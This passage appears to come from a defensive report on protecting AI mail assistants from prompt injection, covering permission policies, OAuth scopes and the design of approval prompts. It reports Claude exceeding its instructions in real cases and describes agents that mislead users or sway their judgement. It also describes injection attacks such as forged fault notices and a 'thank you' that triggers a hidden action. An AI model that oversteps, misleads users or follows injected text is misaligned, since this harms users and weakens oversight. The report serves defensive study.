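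Conseca's policies cannot account in advance for actions that depend on a message's contents. If a user tells the assistant to do whatever the manager's email asks, the policy model has to set permissions before the assistant reads the email, so they may not match what the task needs. Progent can add permissions after the assistant reads the email, but this lets a stranger's text influence which permissions are requested.

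The prototype also trusted file names and email addresses. A sender chooses an attachment's name, so saving the attachment to the user's files could put a stranger's text in the policy model's input. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could contain instructions. A safer version would replace file names with numbers and include only addresses from a protected staff directory.

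### What happens when the policy is wrong

Software will reliably enforce a policy even when the policy is wrong. The example policy for Alice's urgent emails wrongly accepts any recipient whose address contains "@work.com", including `eve@work.com.attacker.example`, which belongs to a different domain. Its condition on the subject is also weak. The assistant writes the subject of a new email, so the word "urgent" there does not prove that anyone sent Alice an urgent message.

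If a policy is too strict, the assistant may be unable to finish its task. Conseca returns the reason for blocking an action so that the assistant can try something else, but the prototype stops after ten failures. The user then has to do the work or ask for a looser policy.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The paper also warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its own limits. Progent's current design has an approval step that prevents it from doing this unnoticed, but the outcome then depends on whoever approves the change.

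People should therefore write and test the outer limits on the assistant's permissions, and a language model should only narrow them for each request. For example, a company could forbid its assistant from ever changing mailbox settings or adding outside guests to an event. A developer could write a rule that compares complete recipient addresses, so that the model only has to fill in the names. If the model made a mistake, it could block legitimate work or allow too much within the outer limits, but it could not remove those limits.

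Rules that apply to single calls also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that sending one email can be harmless while flooding an inbox is not. A limit on messages per request would prevent the flood, but other cases are harder. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for.

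### What administrators can control

In Microsoft Graph, an assistant can act for a signed-in user or on its own. When it acts for a user, the usual permissions to read, change and send that user's mail do not require an administrator's consent. An employee can therefore connect an assistant that has all three properties in Meta's rule, unless the company has stricter rules. `Mail.Read` covers only the employee's own mailbox, while `Mail.Read.Shared` adds any shared mail the employee can access.

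An assistant that acts without a signed-in user needs an administrator's consent. By default, it can read every mailbox in the organisation if it holds `Mail.Read`, and send mail as any user if it holds `Mail.Send`. One hostile email could then expose the whole organisation's correspondence. Administrators can restrict such an assistant to specific mailboxes, and should do so before it reads any mail. Microsoft also offers permissions that cover only selected items in SharePoint, its store for shared files and lists.

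Google applies more of its controls before an application's release. Developers who want restricted scopes must pass a stricter verification, plus a security assessment if they store the data on servers or transmit it. This helps users avoid dishonest or careless developers. But a stranger's email can hijack even an honest developer's assistant, so verification is no reason to grant an assistant more permissions than it needs.

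Google and Microsoft can both limit when an assistant has access. Google has separate Gmail add-on scopes that work only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it. Microsoft's `offline_access` permission keeps an application's access active when the user is away. Microsoft's sign-in library requests this permission by default, so an assistant may hold it even though its developer never decided that the assistant should work unattended.

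OpenAI recommends credentials that expire soon and cover only one resource and action. For a mail assistant, a small program could hold the broad Gmail grant and issue a credential for sending one message to one address. This would give the user rights for a single task, even though Gmail's scopes last much longer. Under OpenAI's guide, the company decides who may use an agent, which data the agent may reach and when it needs approval, even if another firm runs it.

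Administrators also have to review these decisions when products change. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, calls ChatGPT Work "extraordinarily confusing" and reports that OpenAI has kept changing it since announcing it on 9 July 2026. He adds that Anthropic has made a setting called auto mode the default in Claude Code, its programming assistant, for three of its subscription plans.

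After such a change, an administrator can test the limits directly. OpenAI suggests placing harmful instructions in otherwise useful content and following their effects to the system they target. For a mail assistant, the test should include attempts to send an email, invite an outsider to an event, and share a file.

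## When should the assistant ask the user, and does asking work?

An assistant should ask before it does something that the user cannot undo, that other people will see or that a stranger's text may have influenced. It should ask rarely, because people stop reading approval prompts when they get too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

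Products differ in how often they ask users before acting. Of the 63 email applications that Wu and colleagues attacked, 90.48% could act without confirmation. Outside auto mode, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In auto mode, an automated check allows or blocks each action, and Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three subscription plans. Users who want to approve every outgoing message will then have to change a setting.

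### Which actions call for approval?

When Nassi and colleagues graded the damage an attack does to a user's daily life, they considered how hard it was to reverse. A deleted meeting that the user can easily reschedule counts as minor. Damage that takes significant effort to reverse is severe, and the loss of a capability, such as control of an account, is critical.

Other people still know what they saw after a user reverses a change. The recipient of a shared file may already have copied it when the user withdraws access, and guests have already received a meeting's cancellation by the time the user restores it.

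Influence from untrusted content matters because it can turn a routine action into an attack. An email to the accountant is harmless if the user dictated it, but needs a check if the assistant wrote it after reading a stranger's invoice. The table combines these criteria into reasonable defaults.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Who sees the result? | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a message or save a draft | Yes | The user | Never |
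| Move messages to the trash | Yes, for a while | The user | If there are many, or untrusted content influenced the choice |
| Move a meeting | Only partly | The guests | If untrusted content influenced the change |
| Send an email | No | The recipients | Unless the user specified both the recipient and the content |
| Share a file | Only partly | The new readers | Unless the user named the file and the readers |
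| Create a mail filter | Yes, if the user notices it | Often nobody | Always |
| Make a payment | Rarely | The payee | Always |

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers Claude's browser extension, prohibits purchases and permanent deletions whatever the user has allowed. The same rule is sensible for a mail assistant, since a user who wants to empty the trash can do it in a few seconds.

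### What should the prompt show?

A useful prompt shows the exact recipient, the data that will leave and the item that led to the request. Suppose the user has asked the assistant to confirm an order with a supplier. With invented details, the prompt might look like this:

```
Send this email?
To:            orders@supplier.example (you have never written to this address)
Attachment:    Price list 2027.xlsx (only the sales team can read this)
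You asked:     "Reply to the supplier and confirm our order"
Address from:  email received 6 October, 09:14, sender not verified
```

The user can see that nobody asked for the price list to be attached and that the address came from an unverified email. If the prompt showed only a request to send an email to complete the task, the user would have no reason to refuse.

Ordinary software should write every line of the confirmation prompt. It can take the recipient and attachment from the tool call, check the Sent folder for earlier messages to that address and look up who may read the file. It should also display the full text of the email, including anything that formatting would hide. It should put subjects and file names in quotation marks and limit their length, because a sender could name a file "Already approved by IT".

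The last line is the hardest to produce. In an ordinary assistant, software can only search the items for the address and list what the model has read from outsiders. A system that tracks the origin of each value, such as CaMeL, can name the source of the address directly.

As in APPA, the approval must cover only the action on screen, so a changed recipient or attachment needs a new one.

Anthropic also keeps the assistant's own explanations out of the automated check in Claude Code, so that they cannot sway it toward approval. The check is a model that receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The software also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where hostile text would be. When Anthropic left both the explanations and the results in, the check did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had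 exceeded its instructions.

As a result, the check cannot distinguish a value the assistant found in a search result from one it made up. If the software keeps origin labels, a mail prompt can avoid this problem by showing the source without repeating the stranger's text.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Android phones used to show users a list of permissions before they installed an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

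People did have preferences, though. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues asked 36 people about times their apps had used a permission. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block over a third. People could judge a specific use of their data better than an abstract list, which supports naming the exact recipient and file in the prompt.

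The figures for AI agents come mostly from Anthropic. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to its March 2026 article and 97% according to its August article. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They had at least read those plans, though they may often have rejected one because they preferred another approach, not because it was dangerous.

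The experiment is better evidence because the correct response was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

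Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%. Reviewers might do better if auto mode had already removed most of the prompts, but the study did not test this.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in the comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

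A simple model shows why unnecessary prompts do harm. A prompt is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot d \cdot H > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful, $d$ is the chance that the user notices, $H$ is the harm and $c$ is the cost of the interruption. If $d$ falls from 17% to 5%, each prompt loses about 70% of its value but costs just as much. An assistant that asks before every label therefore makes its later question about a payment less effective.

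### How far do the coding results apply to mail?

The decline in attention probably carries over to mail assistants, since it appeared with phone permissions as well as code. The 13.6% figure does not carry over, because most people can judge an email address more easily than a command in a programming tool, and a mail assistant that asks only about consequential actions would show far fewer than 50 prompts in a session.

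Mistakes are also harder to undo in mail than in code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse many bad changes, but a sent email can't be taken back. The commands in the experiment were also obviously dangerous. A wrong account number looks as ordinary as the right one, so users would probably miss it even more often.

Some programmers already treat messages to other people differently from their own code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' work on his behalf. Anthropic's browser guide similarly tells users to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider approving each action themselves, when the task involves money, important files or "messages sent as you".

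### How can a careful user approve an attack?

A user can read every word of a prompt and still approve a harmful action, for example because only one value in the request is wrong. If the user has asked the assistant to pay a supplier, a prompt with the right name and amount but the attacker's account number may look correct. Few people memorize their suppliers' account numbers, so the prompt should show any difference from earlier payments or the approved supplier list.

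The assistant's explanation can also mislead the user. In Wu and colleagues' attacks, a forged fault notice made deleting mail look like necessary maintenance. If the assistant takes the notice as true, it will tell the user that the mailbox is full and ask for permission to delete old messages, which a careful user would find reasonable.

An agent's arguments can sway even experts. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions, the researchers instructed the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their choice in 60% of cases when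 the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed.

The study covered one task, and according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*, the researchers deliberately set up the agents to favour an option. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, whereas approving an attack would be. The result is still a good reason to keep the model's explanation out of an approval prompt, or at least to put it below the facts and label it as the assistant's own view.

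The software may also treat an ordinary reply as consent. In the delayed attacks on Gemini, a routine "thank you" triggered the harmful action, though the user had not approved it. A hijacked assistant could also ask a harmless question in the chat and treat the "yes" as permission for something else. Approval should therefore require a click on a prompt that the model cannot write or answer.

Software may treat a user's genuine instruction as permission for more than the user meant. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Similarly, "sort this out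 with the supplier" does not authorise sending the supplier next year's prices.

### The case for letting the assistant act

If users had to approve every search, label and draft, many would find it faster to do the work themselves. Antipov reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a human reply. Some non-technical employees had agents that monitored their mail and calendars. The study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

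Too many prompts can also make people less safe, because people turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode with no permission checks. Its customer Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards that unprotected mode.

Experienced users may still supervise an agent even when they approve fewer of its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

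This argument is strong for long programming tasks, where the user has time to notice a mistake. It is weaker for mail, because an assistant can send a private file in a single step, before the user can interrupt.

The same study suggests a compromise in which the assistant asks only before irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through Anthropic's public interface for developers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, according to Claude's classification. At that rate, the user would see about one prompt per 125 actions. Nearly half of the actions came from software development, so a mail assistant would probably have to ask more often, but it would still ask far less than one that needed approval for everything.

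### Alternatives to a prompt

**Drafts** are the best default for replies to strangers. The assistant writes the message, and the user reads, edits and sends it in the normal mail program. Editing a draft is part of the user's work, so people may pay more attention to it than to a dialog box. The evidence for this is only indirect, such as the high rejection rate for plans.

Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that after Claude drafts a reply and reports its contents, the user can send it from Gmail or tell Claude to send it. Sending from Gmail is safer because a hijacked assistant could describe one text in the chat and save a different one as the draft. But drafts do not stop an assistant from deleting mail or changing events, and the user may still overlook a wrong address.

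**Delayed sending** holds a finished message for a few minutes and notifies the user, who can cancel it. The user doesn't have to approve every message but still has time to catch an unexpected one. The delay should be longer for new recipients and attachments. Ordinary software, not the assistant, has to write the notice, for the same reasons as with a prompt, and the assistant must not be able to delete the notice or shorten the delay. Delayed sending works only if the user sees the notice in time, so messages the assistant writes overnight should wait until morning.

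**Standing rules** let the assistant send certain messages to known recipients without asking. They suit repetitive work, such as sending meeting times to a colleague, but users tend to make them too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to allow certain commands, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. Claude Code now ignores the broadest ones in auto mode. A good rule for mail would name one exact address and exclude attachments. A rule such as "Always allow replies" would let the assistant answer anyone who writes to the user.

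**An automated check** had the same block rate in the Anthropic experiment however long the session lasted. The company Trajectory Labs also tested auto mode with 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models. But on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is little evidence of what the check added. The attacks had also been developed against an older model and were not adapted to the check. An automated check is useful for reducing how often the user is prompted, but it should not be able to approve a payment to a new account or send private files to a stranger.

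**Asking only when untrusted data reaches a sensitive action** makes the best use of the user's attention. The assistant sends an email the user dictates to Priya, but asks first if the address or the decision to write came from a stranger's message. This requires reliable labels showing where data came from, and a single newsletter could taint enough data to make the prompts as frequent as before. The approach therefore works best when a separate model reads the mail.

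An assistant that works unattended has nobody to ask, and it should never treat the lack of an answer as approval. When Anthropic's Claude Code runs without a user interface, it stops after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. A mail assistant usually has less drastic options, such as saving the message as a draft and continuing with the rest of the inbox.
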